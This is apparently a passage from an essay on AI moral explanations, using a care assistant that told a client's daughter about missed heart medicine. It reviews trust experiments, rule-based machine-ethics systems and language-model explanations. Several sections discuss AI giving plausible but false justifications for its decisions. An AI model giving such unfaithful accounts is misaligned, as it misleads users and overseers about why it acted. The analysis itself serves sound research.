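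One reply is that the company has to be consistent. If the assistant told one client's daughter and kept quiet about another client in the same position, the company must point to a difference between them that people recognise as a reason. Which floor a client lives on counts only if it affects how quickly someone could help. Past decisions also limit later ones. Once the company has defended telling a relative after three days without a critical drug, it can't easily defend silence after four, because the danger has grown and the reasons for silence haven't changed. But the three-day decision doesn't settle a case in which both the danger is greater and the disclosure reveals more. A company can also be consistently wrong, for example by always undervaluing privacy. And each client sees only his own case, so someone with access to the records would have to check for consistency.

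The company can limit itself further by stating its priorities before anything happens. Binns thinks that having to meet public standards makes decision-makers consider the ethics of their systems in advance. Suppose the company publishes this rule: "A serious danger to life comes before our promise of privacy, provided that we reveal only what is needed to prevent it." It could no longer defend silence in the man's case by saying that privacy comes first, but it could still argue about what counts as "serious". Defining it as "72 hours without a critical drug" would prevent most of that argument, but the assistant would then stay silent about a man who was in grave danger after 71 hours. Ross had reason to resist fixed rankings, so the company will probably want to keep some room for judgment, and the objection still applies to whatever room it keeps.

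Naming defeaters commits the company more firmly. If the letter says the assistant would have kept quiet if a nurse had been on the way, an engineer can add a nurse to the record of that evening and run the assistant on it again. If the assistant still tells the daughter, the letter was false. The company can also honour the statement in future cases, which provides the commitment that Peters says AI explanation systems lack. It might keep a list of every defeater it has named to a client and test each new version of the program against the full list before release.

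Nobody can name every defeater in advance, though, because a case may depend on something the company never considered, such as a daughter having stolen from her father. But if the company could freely add exceptions afterwards, it could again justify any decision its system made. It should therefore admit when an exception is new, explain it, and apply it to everyone from then on. The company could still invent an exception to suit one case, but an opposite exception in a later case would be hard to defend.

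Even with all these commitments, the company could still defend either decision in some cases. The objection is right about those cases, and the company should admit this to the man instead of claiming that the danger clearly prevailed. A welfare program doesn't remove this freedom, however, because somebody has to choose its inputs. The company set his distress at 25 points and got a total of +15 for telling his daughter. If it had chosen 45 points, the total would have been −5, and the assistant would have kept quiet.

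## How do people respond to moral explanations from machines?

The company's five-part letter gives the man more to argue with than a list of weights or a welfare score would, but he might read the apology, feel better and never argue. Psychologists and roboticists have run experiments on how people judge a machine that has done something they object to, and on whether people follow a machine's moral advice. Their results suggest that good reasons can improve people's opinion of a machine while doing little to change what they decide.

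### Justifying an act that people object to

A robot working among people must sometimes break one norm to keep another, and somebody is likely to disapprove either way. *The Power of Justifications to Repair Human-Robot Trust, Even Under Moral Disagreement*, a 2025 preprint, tests whether a robot can recover trust by justifying itself. A justification gives the robot's reason for acting, as a mere explanation does, but also identifies the norms and values the action upheld. In the care case, "I wrote to your daughter because the log showed three missed doses" would be a mere explanation. Adding "Protecting your life matters more than keeping this secret" would make it a justification.

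In three experiments with 3,596 participants, justifications from a robot reduced moral disapproval and restored its perceived trustworthiness more than mere explanations did. This happened even when participants thought the robot had made the wrong choice. They still blamed it for breaking the norm, but credited it with being generally competent to make such decisions.

The man could react in the same way. He might still think that his daughter should never have heard about his tablets, yet leave the assistant switched on. His remaining resentment wouldn't mean that the letter had failed. If the promise really counted, he is entitled to some resentment, and the letter shouldn't remove all of it. But a justification in this sense only has to name the value that took priority. "I was protecting your life" qualifies without mentioning the promise, so the advantage of justifications doesn't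 show that people also benefit from hearing the reasons against the decision.

In *Would You Trust Me Now?*, Mélot-Chesnel and De Graaf compared how people respond when a robot lets someone down and then apologises, denies it or offers compensation. Denial made people more uncomfortable than the other two, whether the robot had shown a lack of competence or of integrity.

A smaller experiment at Chalmers University of Technology in Gothenburg found no significant benefit from explanations. Welzel, Wohlrab and Obaid (2025), in *Trustworthy Conflict Resolution in Human-Robot Interactions*, gave 20 people dot-to-dot puzzles and put red tape about a metre from each person's chair to mark a comfort zone. They told the participants that no robot should cross the line. Pepper, a humanoid robot 1.2 metres tall, then had to come within half a metre to "scan" the puzzle. Each participant went through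 four versions, in which the robot either asked for permission to cross or crossed without asking, each with and without a reason. The reason began "I need information from you for my next task".

After each version, the participants rated the robot on six five-point scales, which the researchers averaged into a trust score. Trust was clearly higher when the robot had asked (p < 0.001). Giving a reason made no significant difference (p = 0.49; chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about half the time). In interviews afterwards, one man said the reason may have reduced his discomfort but he still wouldn't accept the behaviour. A woman said the robot should explain itself before crossing or not at all.

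With 20 participants, the researchers could easily have missed a modest benefit. The robot also gave a poor reason. It mentioned its task but no value that the participant might share, so the reason was a mere explanation in the preprint's sense, and the two results are compatible. The strong effect of asking matters more for the care company. When it installs the assistant, it could ask the man whether and when his daughter may hear about missed medicine. That might do more for his trust than any letter sent afterwards, because he would have had a say in the exception to the privacy he was promised.

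### Taking moral advice from a chatbot

Suppose the company leaves the decision to a nurse, and the assistant only recommends that she call the daughter. If the assistant gives its reasons, she should be able to weigh them and reject the recommendation when they are poor. Experiments with laypeople give little reason to think she would.

*ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2025) used the footbridge dilemma, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pushes a stranger off a bridge into its path, killing him. In May 2023, participants read a transcript in which somebody asked whether it would be right to sacrifice one person to save five. They then judged whether pushing the stranger would be right.

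The researchers varied the transcript in three ways, making eight conditions. The advice either favoured or opposed the sacrifice. The researchers either kept the argument in the advice or cut it, leaving only the recommendation. They attributed the advice either to ChatGPT, which had written all of it, or to an unnamed moral adviser. As preregistered, they counted only the 1,269 participants who could say afterwards who had advised them and what the advice was. The table shows the percentage in each condition who thought that pushing was right.

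| Stated source of the advice | Argument included? | Advised to push | Advised not to push |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Yes | 70% | 27% |
| ChatGPT | No | 77% | 23% |
| Moral adviser | Yes | 75% | 18% |
| Moral adviser | No | 78% | 19% |

The direction of the advice made a difference of 43 to 59 percentage points. Removing the argument from the advice made no significant difference, whoever the supposed adviser was. Every participant got some advice, so we can't tell from the figures how far it moved people from the view they would otherwise have taken. But most people normally reject pushing the stranger, and more than two-thirds of participants accepted it when the advice was to push.

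The participants did notice the arguments. On a scale from 0 to 6, they rated the plausibility of ChatGPT's advice at 3.95 on average with an argument and 3.29 without, but they followed it no more often when it came with an argument. Krügel and colleagues suggest that people find a moral dilemma distressing, welcome any way out of it, and then look for a justification for having taken the advice. As evidence, they report that among participants who followed the advice, those who thought it came from ChatGPT found the same reasoned advice more plausible than those who thought it came from a moral adviser (4.31 against 3.79). On this account, people who couldn't justify their choice by the chatbot's moral authority justified it by the quality of the argument.

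That last step is weaker than the main result. Random assignment makes the whole groups comparable, but not the people within each group who chose to follow the advice. Some participants may have distrusted chatbots and followed ChatGPT only if they found its advice especially plausible, which would produce the same gap. Among all participants, the gap was only about 0.2 points. The 2026 journal version, *Justification optional*, says more tentatively that advice "might" offer an easy escape from a dilemma.

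Few people will ever face the footbridge dilemma, and ChatGPT wrote those answers in December 2022. Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, used a later model, GPT-4o, and more ordinary problems. In one, someone has agreed to sell an old laptop to his uncle for $200 and then finds he could get $300 for it online.

In their third experiment, 663 participants first gave their own view of a dilemma like this, then asked a chatbot called AdviceAI about other problems, and finally read its recommendation to take the selfish option. Some got sensible reasons, such as what the seller could do with another $100. Others got only a neutral restatement of the problem after the recommendation, to keep the length similar. The rest got nonsense, including a warning that laptops become sentient and a prediction by "mythical fortune-telling squirrels".

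The bare recommendation moved people about 7 points towards the selfish option on a 100-point scale. Sensible reasons moved them roughly 10 points, judging by the averages, but the difference was not statistically significant. Nonsensical reasons moved people about 7 points in the opposite direction, though the researchers had not predicted this and advise caution about it. Landes and colleagues conclude that people check whether advice seems good enough and defer to it if they see nothing obviously wrong.

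Reasons might still persuade people when they contain new information. These results don't rule that out, since most people can work out for themselves that $300 is more than $200 and that five lives are more than one. But the assistant might tell the nurse something she didn't know, such as that the man's lights have been on at three every morning this week, and that could change her mind even if a familiar argument wouldn't.

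### Why a better opinion doesn't mean more influence

The preprint on robots found that justifications matter, and Krügel and colleagues found that they don't, but the two teams measured different things. People who judge a robot's completed act are partly forming an opinion of the robot, while people who take advice about the footbridge dilemma are deciding whether it's right to push a man off the bridge. A good reason can affect one of these judgments without affecting the other.

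In one experiment by Landes and colleagues, participants rated AdviceAI as most trustworthy when it gave sensible reasons, less trustworthy when it gave none, and least trustworthy when it gave nonsensical ones. But sensible reasons didn't persuade them significantly more than no reasons at all.

The same thing happened when the researchers varied the adviser. In their first experiment, 189 people read identical advice from either ChatGPT or a philosopher called Frederick Shields. They rated Shields as more reliable, but his advice was no more persuasive. In the second, with 490 people, some participants used a version of AdviceAI that the researchers had instructed to be useless. When one asked about teammates who weren't doing their share, it suggested daily interpretive dance and three kinds of potted plant. On a scale from −50 to 50, participants rated the quality of the useless version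 at −33 on average and the good version at 38. Both versions then gave the same sensible advice about a dilemma that participants had answered at the start. When participants answered it again, the researchers found no evidence that those who had used the useless version were harder to persuade.

People can also think well of a machine that gives no reasons. Delphi is a language model trained to answer moral questions, and participants in one experiment questioned it through either a humanlike robot or a web page. They rated its moral competence highly and considered it trustworthy, although it fell short by not justifying its answers. But they hesitated to rely on such systems in the future. They might have been less hesitant if Delphi had given reasons, but comparing the robot with the web page couldn't test that.

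If nurses respond like these participants, putting one in charge of the decision so that she can explain it to the man helps less than it seemed to. If she rings the daughter because the assistant recommended it and thinks of the reasons afterwards, her explanation is a rationalisation too. Asking her to write down her own view first may not be enough, since the participants in the AdviceAI experiments did that and still shifted their views. A nurse who knows her patient and will have to answer for the decision may well take more care than someone earning $1.25 for a five-minute survey about trolley problems, but that needs testing with nurses.

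### One principle or several

Most of these experiments vary whether a machine gives reasons or how good the reasons are. The case for the five-part form depends on the more specific claim that laypeople are better served by several considerations than by a single principle.

In *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian*, Myers and Everett (2025) compared responses to human and artificial advisers across four preregistered studies with 2,604 participants. Some advisers gave utilitarian advice, such as accepting harm to one person for a greater good. Participants trusted artificial advisers less than human ones, and they particularly distrusted utilitarian advisers, whether human or artificial. They also expected machines to be utilitarian. Even when they agreed with a machine's decision, they expected to disagree with the machine more in future than with a human adviser.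 Medical Economics reports that participants preferred advisers who stuck to moral rules, especially in cases of direct harm.

An older experiment on companion robots, *An Explorative Comparison of Blame Attributions to Companion Robots* (Wächter and Lindner, 2018), is closer to the care case. It found that a utilitarian robot attracted the most blame across several dilemmas, most significantly in everyday ones. It suggests that companion robots may do better with rules or values than utilitarian calculation. The company should therefore expect trouble if it tells the man only that disclosure scored +15.

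But distrust of utilitarian advisers is not evidence for pluralism. In a sacrificial dilemma, an adviser who switches from a utilitarian principle to a moral rule usually recommends a different action as well as giving a different reason. Myers and Everett reduced this problem by designing their studies to account for whether participants agreed with the action. A larger problem is that a non-utilitarian adviser can also rely on a single principle, such as "Killing people is just wrong", and people may like that principle without wanting to hear about any others.

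Myers and Everett review research on human decision-makers that gives a little more support to the plural form. People were less distrustful of someone who chose a utilitarian sacrifice if that person said the decision had been very difficult. They also preferred someone who respected other people's wishes, even when that meant breaking a moral norm, to someone who followed rules regardless of the harm. Both findings suggest that it helps to acknowledge what the losing side had in its favour. Other research in the same review points to predictability instead. When researchers made utilitarian decision-makers seem more predictable, people no longer judged them to be less moral than rule-followers. If people want predictability, the company might do just as well by keeping its welfare program and publishing the principle behind it.

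None of these experiments holds the decision fixed and varies only whether the explanation cites one principle or several. To do that, researchers could tell every participant that the assistant had written to the daughter. Half would read a letter based on expected welfare, and half a five-part letter of the same length with the same facts about the man's health. Researchers would need two versions of the assistant, so that each letter truthfully described the program it came from.

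The researchers would need to test understanding, prediction and contestation as well as trust in the letter, because the argument for plural explanations was about those three things. They would need to ask participants to predict what the assistant would do about a missed vitamin, or about a disclosure that the man would never discover. They could also put an error in the log and see who objected to it. If readers of the welfare letter predicted their program just as well and caught just as many errors, the case for the five-part form would be much weaker. Without such results, that case rests on philosophical argument and on an assumption about how ordinary people read letters.

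### Raised trust and warranted trust

Even if the man trusts the five-part letter more than the others, he may be wrong to do so. An explanation *raises* trust if people think better of the system after hearing it, but the extra trust is *warranted* only if the system has the qualities the explanation leads them to expect. A letter that describes careful weighing of the promise against the danger warrants more trust in the assistant only if both affect the assistant's decision.

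Several of the experiments used explanations that were false or wrongly attributed. In the Chalmers experiment, a person operated Pepper by remote control, so the robot had not decided anything when it explained why it "had to" cross the line. Krügel and colleagues credited ChatGPT's arguments to a moral adviser who had not written them. Such deceptions are common in psychology and let researchers change one thing at a time, but participants were responding to wording and labels and could not find out what had produced the decision or the advice.

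A false justification may therefore work as well as a true one, as long as it is plausible. Participants rejected the squirrels, so people do screen out absurd reasons. They would find it much harder to spot the false reason in the invented replay, where the assistant cited the missed heart medicine although the words "worried sick" had tipped the decision, because nothing in that answer sounds wrong. He would probably trust the assistant more for giving it.

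A plausible explanation can reduce people's suspicions whether or not those suspicions are justified. In *Plausible Explanations Reduce Phantom Cost Perception in HRI*, Lebrun, Bartneck and Vonasch studied how people respond when a robot makes an overly generous offer, such as a cookie plus two dollars. Without a good enough explanation, people imagine hidden risks or bad intentions, and a plausible explanation reduces this tendency. That is useful if the offer is honest, but if there is a catch, the explanation weakens a reasonable doubt.

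Tone has a similar effect, and a company could change its assistant's tone without changing its decisions. According to PsyPost's *New research reveals how humans judge the moral minds of artificial intelligence*, participants generally found a warm chatbot more trustworthy when little was at stake. When the stakes were high, they attributed more moral agency to a chatbot with a competent manner, particularly if it recommended a utilitarian trade-off.

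People can't rely on introspection to protect them, either. In *The moral authority of ChatGPT* (2023), Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl found that ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influenced people who knew it came from a chatbot, and that these people underestimated its influence. The participants who met the useless AdviceAI correctly rated it as poor, but the evidence suggests that its next recommendation still influenced them.

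Researchers could measure warranted trust by giving some participants a true justification and others a false one for the same decision, then checking whether those given the true one trusted the system more. They probably wouldn't if they had only the letter to go on. The man could judge the letter better if the company also sent him the results of replays, such as "We changed the heart medicine to a vitamin, and the assistant kept quiet." If his trust rose when the replays matched the letter and fell when they didn't, it would depend on how the program works. A survey of how satisfied clients are with their letters wouldn't measure this, and it would favour the most convincing writer, even one who had never looked at the program.

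## Can systems built on explicit moral rules explain their decisions?

The man with the heart condition would have less to fear from a persuasive letter if the company generated it from the same rules it used to make the decision. Researchers in machine ethics, the field that tries to build moral constraints into machines, have designed several systems that could work this way. Like Horty's default rules, these systems express moral considerations in a form people can read, so a program can search them for the reasons behind a particular choice.

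### Scoring actions against duties

The *value-driven agent*, which Michael Anderson and Susan Leigh Anderson developed with Vincent Berenz, controls a robot that looks after an elderly patient. The robot can charge its battery, remind the patient to take his medicine, engage him if he has been still for too long, warn him that it will notify an overseer, notify the overseer, or go back to waiting for a task. It therefore faces much the same problem as the assistant in the man's flat.

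*Representation, Justification and Explanation in a Value Driven Agent* (Liao, Anderson and Anderson, 2018) works through a case in which a robot has reminded a patient about his medicine and he has refused it. The robot's battery is full. A decision tree, which the program derived from examples supplied by an ethicist, turns these facts into scores from −2 (the action violates a duty a lot) to 2 (it satisfies the duty a lot).

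| Action | Keep commitments | Stay ready for work | Prevent harm | Do good | Respect autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warn | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Notify | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | −2 |
| Wait | 0 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Charge | 0 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Engage | 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Remind again | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |

Two further duties, to avoid a lack of interaction and to prevent long immobility, score 0 for every action here.

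The robot compares the actions in pairs, using a principle made of ten clauses, rather than adding up their scores. Each clause sets how far ahead one action must be on some duties, and how far behind it may fall on others, to count as the better of the two. Under the seventh clause, an action is better if it is at least one degree better at preventing harm, no worse at preventing immobility, at most one degree worse at keeping commitments and at most two degrees worse at doing good. Warning is better than charging under this clause, because it is two degrees better at preventing harm and equal on the other three duties. It is also better than notifying, under a different clause, because it prevents as much harm and intrudes less on the patient's autonomy, so the robot warns him.

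A learning program derived the clauses from ethicists' judgments about pairs of actions, using cases where the ethicists agreed on the duties involved, the scores and the better action. The program started with a principle so loose that it ranked every action above every other, then tightened it until it matched all the choices the ethicists had made and none that they had rejected. The finished principle also applies to cases the ethicists never considered.

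### Turning the scores into arguments

The original agent couldn't explain its choices, because much of the knowledge behind them was informal and partly implicit. Liao and colleagues make this knowledge explicit by converting the scores and clauses into an *argument graph*, a diagram in which points are arguments and arrows show which arguments attack which. An action that satisfies at least one duty gets an argument in its favour. If one action is preferable to another under a clause, the clause and the better action together form an argument against the worse one.

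An argument that combines the seventh clause with the scores for warning attacks the argument for charging. Nothing attacks the argument for warning, so it stands, and charging is ruled out. In words, preventing some harm to the patient, even if this somewhat reduces his autonomy, is better than keeping the robot ready for work. Warning and charging score equally badly on the duty to do good, so the explanation omits that duty.

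The patient could also ask why the robot didn't simply remind him again. Another reminder would have satisfied none of the robot's duties at that point, so the program never built an argument for it. Liao and colleagues extend the method to disputed facts. If one sensor reading indicates a full battery and another a low one, evidence of a battery fault defeats the "full" reading. An assistant built this way could treat "he has not taken his tablets" as an assumption, and drop it on learning that he had been taking them from an old packet.

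These explanations are faithful in that they cite the clauses and scores that determine the result. Liao and colleagues prove that the actions their graph supports are exactly those that the agent could rank first. The graph may not reproduce the order in which the agent worked, since a sorting routine might have placed charging below waiting without comparing charging with warning.

The explanation still gives the patient a poor understanding of what the rule allows. The seventh clause sets no limit on how much autonomy he can lose, but if he hears that preventing harm took priority over avoiding a small loss of autonomy, he may suppose that a large loss would have changed the result. He would learn more from the clause itself, translated into plain English, than from an account of how it applied that evening.

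He might question the scores too. Although he has just refused his medicine, waiting scores 1 for doing good and warning him scores −1. There may be sensible reasons for this, but the program can only show him the numbers. It also can't explain why preventing harm should take priority over autonomy, because Liao and colleagues had not yet connected the principle to the cases from which the program learned it. An explanation such as "The ethicists agreed about these four cases, and this clause follows from them" would give him reasoning he could dispute.

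### Reasons from a formula

HERA (Hybrid Ethical Reasoning Agents) is a software library that represents an entire moral principle as a logical formula and checks whether an action satisfies it. Lindner and Möllney's *Extracting Reasons for Moral Judgments Under Various Ethical Principles* adds a way to explain the verdict. In its main example, a runaway trolley is about to kill person 1. A bystander can pull a lever to send it down another track, where it will kill person 2 instead.

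Someone must first give HERA a model of the case that states the available actions, what causes what, which outcomes are good or bad, and what the bystander intends. Under the *do-no-harm principle*, an action is permissible if and only if it causes nothing bad. HERA counts an action as causing an outcome if the outcome would not have happened without the action. Person 2 would have lived if the bystander hadn't pulled the lever, so the principle forbids pulling it, though it permits refraining.

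The formula for refraining has four parts, covering the death and the survival of each person. Each part requires that if the outcome is bad, refraining doesn't cause it. Reading out all four parts would be accurate but tedious, so the program searches for a shorter explanation.

A *sufficient reason* is a smallest set of facts that guarantees the verdict. After the bystander refrains, person 1 is dead and person 2 is alive, so these are the only outcomes that refraining could have caused. That leaves two sufficient reasons:

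- Refraining doesn't cause person 1's death, and it doesn't cause person 2's survival.
- Refraining doesn't cause person 1's death, and person 2's survival isn't bad.

A *necessary reason* is one without which the verdict would have been different. Person 1's death is bad, so if refraining had caused it, refraining would have been forbidden. One necessary reason is therefore that refraining doesn't cause that death. Another is that either refraining doesn't cause person 2's survival or that survival isn't bad. For this second reason to fail and change the verdict, both parts would have to be false.

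HERA then looks for a necessary reason that is also part of a sufficient one, an idea that Lindner and Möllney adapt from the philosopher J. L. Mackie. Only one reason qualifies, so the explanation is that refraining is permissible because it doesn't cause the death of person 1.

Sufficient reasons help a listener see the pattern behind a verdict, and necessary reasons show what change would have reversed it. Sometimes no reason is both necessary and part of a sufficient one. If pulling the lever killed both people, either death alone would be enough to forbid it, so neither would be necessary. The care company could face the same problem if the man had missed three days of heart medicine and also complained of chest pain. If either fact alone would have led the assistant to tell his daughter, the letter should say so, because the assistant would still have told her if only one of them had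 been corrected.

HERA's explanation of refraining is concise and accurate about the program, but it doesn't mention that person 1 dies. The do-no-harm principle forbids an action only if it causes something bad, so it can't represent a consideration that was weighed and outweighed. The explanation also depends on how the modeller described the case. Lindner and Möllney represent refraining as a special action that never appears in the causal equations, so it can't cause anything. If the company modelled the assistant's silence in the same way, silence would be permissible however ill the man became. His daughter would be told that the assistant "did not cause" his collapse as if the program had found this, when the model had assumed it.

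Lindner and Möllney acknowledge this dependence on the model. Under their version of a *deontological* principle, which judges the action itself and not its consequences, pulling the lever is permissible because the modeller rated it as neutral. According to many textbooks, deontology forbids pulling the lever, and HERA would produce that verdict if someone gave the action a negative value.

They also doubt that an explanation should always cite a principle. In an example from the philosopher Michael Stocker, someone visits a friend in hospital. Telling the friend "I came because visiting you causes no harm" would be dreadful, because he wants to hear that the visitor cares about him. Explanations can also be slow to produce. HERA explains the trolley verdict very quickly under the do-no-harm principle, but under the more complex principle of double effect, the search takes several minutes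 on a desktop computer.

### Several sets of norms

The man, the company and the law may all have views about what the assistant should do. The *Jiminy advisor*, which takes its name from Pinocchio's cricket, gives each such stakeholder its own set of norms and looks for a recommendation that settles their conflicts. Liao, Pardo and colleagues (2023), in *The Jiminy Advisor*, illustrate it with a smart speaker that overhears evidence of a danger to many lives. Three stakeholders supply norms:

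- *The law* requires the speaker to comply with the law, and requires companies doing business in Norway to follow the GDPR.
- *The user* wants devices that collect data to protect people's privacy, and wants devices that learn of a grave danger to society to report it.
- *The manufacturer* wants a speaker that detects such a danger to collect data without explicit permission. It also states that a company registered in Norway counts as doing business there.

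Someone also has to state which recommendations conflict. In this model, protecting privacy conflicts with reporting the threat, collecting data without permission and, more surprisingly, complying with the law. Jiminy can then resolve the disagreement in up to four ways.

| Level | What Jiminy considers | What it finds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Each stakeholder's norms separately | The law favours legal compliance, the user favours privacy, and the manufacturer favours collecting data |
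| 2 | All their arguments together | Either collect data and report the threat, or protect privacy |
| 3 | New arguments that combine different stakeholders' norms | Comply with the law, report and follow the GDPR; or collect data and report; or follow the GDPR and protect privacy |
| 4 | The same arguments, with the stakeholders ranked | Comply with the law, report and follow the GDPR |

At the third level, the manufacturer's statement about registration combines with the law's norm about the GDPR to produce an argument that neither stakeholder had made alone, but here it only makes the disagreement worse. The fourth level resolves the disagreement with two of Jiminy's own rules, which rank the law above the manufacturer if the device collects data and above the user if there is a grave danger.

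The stakeholders may not know each other's norms, so each of them needs an explanation of the result. The manufacturer can learn that its argument for collecting data lost because the law outranks it when a device collects data. The user can learn that his argument for privacy lost to the argument for complying with the law, which outranks him because the speaker detected a danger. Reporting then went ahead because his privacy argument was the only one against it. The two explanations follow different paths through the same graph. Liao, Pardo and colleagues suggest presenting them as dialogues, and cite other research on fitting an explanation to what each listener already knows.

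The user may find his explanation unsatisfying because it mainly covers whose norms took priority, and he needs to know why a danger should put the law above him. A better explanation is already in the model. He himself wanted devices to report grave dangers, and that wish conflicted with another of his. He could understand this without knowing how anyone was ranked.

Liao, Pardo and colleagues also describe a variation in which the law permits the speaker not to protect privacy, instead of requiring it to comply with the GDPR. Combining the norms at the third level then settles the matter, and the speaker again complies with the law and reports the threat. Because nobody has to be ranked, the user would receive a different explanation for losing his privacy.

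Jiminy can handle only situations that its stakeholders foresaw, though they can amend their norms later. It also takes the ranking rules as given. In urgent cases it may have to stop before the fourth level, and the earlier levels give less complete explanations even when the recommendation is the same. A visitor whose voice the speaker records has no say unless somebody includes her as a stakeholder. The man's daughter would also have no say if the assistant's norms came only from her father, the company and the law.

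### Explanations as a by-product

Liao and colleagues added arguments to an agent that already made decisions in another way. In *Towards a Framework Combining Machine Ethics and Machine Explainability*, Baum, Hermanns and Speith (2019) propose that a machine should instead decide by weighing arguments. The machine could store the arguments that led to each decision, so the explanation would be a by-product of deciding.

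One example is a hospital robot that serves three patients and has a limited battery. A patient might request a glass of water or resuscitation, but the robot has only the probability of each task, because patients who could specify the task might claim that everything was urgent. The robot builds an argument for each pairing of a possible situation with a moral principle that applies in it. It weighs each argument by the probability of the situation and the importance of the principle, then combines the results to choose between answering the request and recharging.

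Suppose the robot leaves a patient waiting and recharges. The stored graph could show that the robot had calculated that the request was probably for water, and that it would have been stranded if it had gone. An inspector could then check whether the probability was reasonable. This check is more useful than judging the decision by facts the robot didn't have.

A stored graph still isn't an explanation that a patient could read. Ten unknown yes-or-no facts allow up to 1,024 situations, and if three principles apply in each, the graph begins with 3,072 arguments. Somebody has to choose which to mention, and a selection can mislead even if every argument in it played a part. Baum and colleagues leave open how to turn the graph into an explanation. They also acknowledge that a graph built afterwards for a black-box system might be a rationalisation.

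One way to choose is to let the listener ask about a particular alternative. Lindner and Möllney describe a planning system by Borgo and colleagues in which users propose their own plan and the program compares it with the one it chose. *Understanding a Robot's Guiding Ethical Principles via Automatically Generated Explanations* (Krarup, Lindner and colleagues, 2022) applies this approach to ethics. Users suggest changes to a robot's plan and receive an explanation that contrasts the original plan with the changed one. The paper's user study indicates that these explanations help people understand the principles behind a plan.

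The man might ask, "Why didn't you remind me once more and then ring a nurse?" The assistant could test this plan against its rules and reply that the nurse was two hours away and his daughter only twenty minutes. It can do this only if its model includes nurses. If the designers left them out, the assistant can't give a reason for rejecting the nurse and should tell him it never considered one.

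Another approach is to label the rules with the principles they serve. *fEDM+* (2026) is a framework for ethical decisions based on fuzzy logic, in which a claim such as "the risk is high" can be partly true. It traces each decision back to moral principles. This would help the man, because he would learn more from "we wanted to protect you from harm" than from the number of the rule the system applied. But a person has to connect the rule to the principle. Suppose the company adopted its 72-hour rule to avoid lawsuits and a designer labelled it "preventing harm". The trace would include the correct label for the rule, but the man would still get a false account of why the company had it.

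### What someone has to supply

If a company generates explanations directly from the rules its assistant uses, the explanations accurately reflect how the assistant made its decisions. People don't have to guess what caused a decision, as they do when a language model describes its own. An engineer can also check the reasons by rerunning the decision with the same inputs.

That protects the man from being misled about how the program reached its decision, but the program may still describe his situation badly. Somebody had to decide that respecting autonomy is a duty, that refusing to intervene doesn't cause harm, or that the law outranks the user. An explanation can report these choices accurately without giving him any reason to accept them. It also can't include a consideration that the developers left out of the model, so they may not notice the omission.

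A readable model can also be too simple to capture how people decide. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, interviewed twenty people about which patient should receive a kidney and asked them to explain their choices. The participants gave different weights to the patients' characteristics, which a model could represent by giving each person their own weights. But they also decided in different ways, and some used shortcuts to simplify the choice. Some changed their minds, and some weren't confident in their answers, for example because they lacked information.

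Suppose two people are each deciding which patient should get a kidney. One gives points for youth, having children and years on the waiting list, and chooses the patient with the highest total. The other looks first at who would live longest with the kidney and considers children only if there is little difference. They may make the same choice in nearly every case. A program that fits a points system to both people's choices would predict them well, but its explanation of the second person's choices would be wrong, because she never weighed having children against life expectancy.

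The interviews are a small qualitative study, so they can't show how common each way of deciding is. They also don't show that an allocation program should copy people's shortcuts. A hospital might prefer a consistent points system because tired people stop looking after the first difference they notice. In that case it should defend the system as a good rule and not tell patients that the system reproduces how people reason about kidneys.

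The same uncertainty affects the cases the value-driven agent learns from. Its method uses only cases on which ethicists agree, which excludes those where they disagree or hesitate. Its principle will still give an answer in many of the excluded cases, and the patient cannot tell from the answer that the experts might have been divided.

### If we know the reasons, why use AI?

Scott Robbins (2019) argues in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch* that the demand for explainable AI undermines the case for using AI. An explanation is useful only to people who already know which considerations are acceptable for the decision. If a bank learns that its system refused a loan because of the applicant's postcode, it can't tell whether the refusal was a mistake unless it knows whether postcodes should count. But if the bank knows which considerations should count, it can write them into an ordinary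 program and doesn't need machine learning.

The care company faces this dilemma. If it knows that three days without a critical drug justify telling a relative, it needs only a clock and a list of critical drugs to decide when to tell her. If it doesn't know what would justify telling her, an explanation that cites the three days won't help it decide whether the assistant was right.

The best reply is that people can know which considerations are acceptable without knowing how to program them. The ethicists who trained the value-driven agent agreed about the duties and about particular cases, but they needed a learning program to find clauses that fitted all the cases. Anyone could then read the seventh clause and object that it allows any loss of autonomy, however large. Robbins could answer that the company should now run the corrected clauses as ordinary automation and retire the learning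 program. It probably should, but it would still have needed the learning program to find the clauses in the first place.

Applying a consideration can also be harder than accepting it. Everyone may agree that serious danger to the man counts, while nobody can write a rule that detects it from signs such as shorter messages and lights on at three in the morning. A learned model would still be useful for predicting the danger, even if an explicit rule set the threshold for telling a relative. People can also recognise good reasons they would never have listed in advance. A nurse might not think of the lights herself, but she can judge whether they should count when an explanation mentions them.

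This reply depends on people being able to judge a consideration when they see it. Some of the people in the kidney interviews weren't confident in their own decisions, and an explanation can't give them the standard they lack. Robbins is also right about the simplest cases. If the company has settled on the 72-hour rule, training a network to imitate that rule gains the company nothing, and the man loses a rule he could have read for himself.

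## Do language models' moral explanations show how they decide?

The man can read a 72-hour rule himself. But if the company builds the assistant on a language model instead, the assistant may have no such rule, and the obvious way to find out why it told his daughter is to ask it.

In 2021, Jiang and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI released Delphi, a language model trained on about 1.7 million examples of people's moral judgments. Users typed in an act and got back a short verdict such as "It's wrong", with no indication of what would change it. ClarifyDelphi, which Pyatkin and colleagues published in 2023, asked a question before judging and was trained to favor questions whose possible answers would lead to the most different verdicts. Rao and colleagues then trained models to write circumstances that make an act more or less acceptable, with a reason for each. But a model that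 can describe what usually reverses a verdict about breaking confidences may still be wrong about what would reverse its own verdict.

### Why a fluent explanation can be wrong

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on the text so far. If the assistant replies to the daughter and the man then asks why, the model continues with words that fit his question and the earlier reply. Nothing in this procedure requires the model to use a record of how it produced that reply. Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer, so the reasoning can influence the answer. But the daughter's message is still part of the text, so the words "worried sick" can affect the answer directly, even if the written reasoning discusses only heart medicine.

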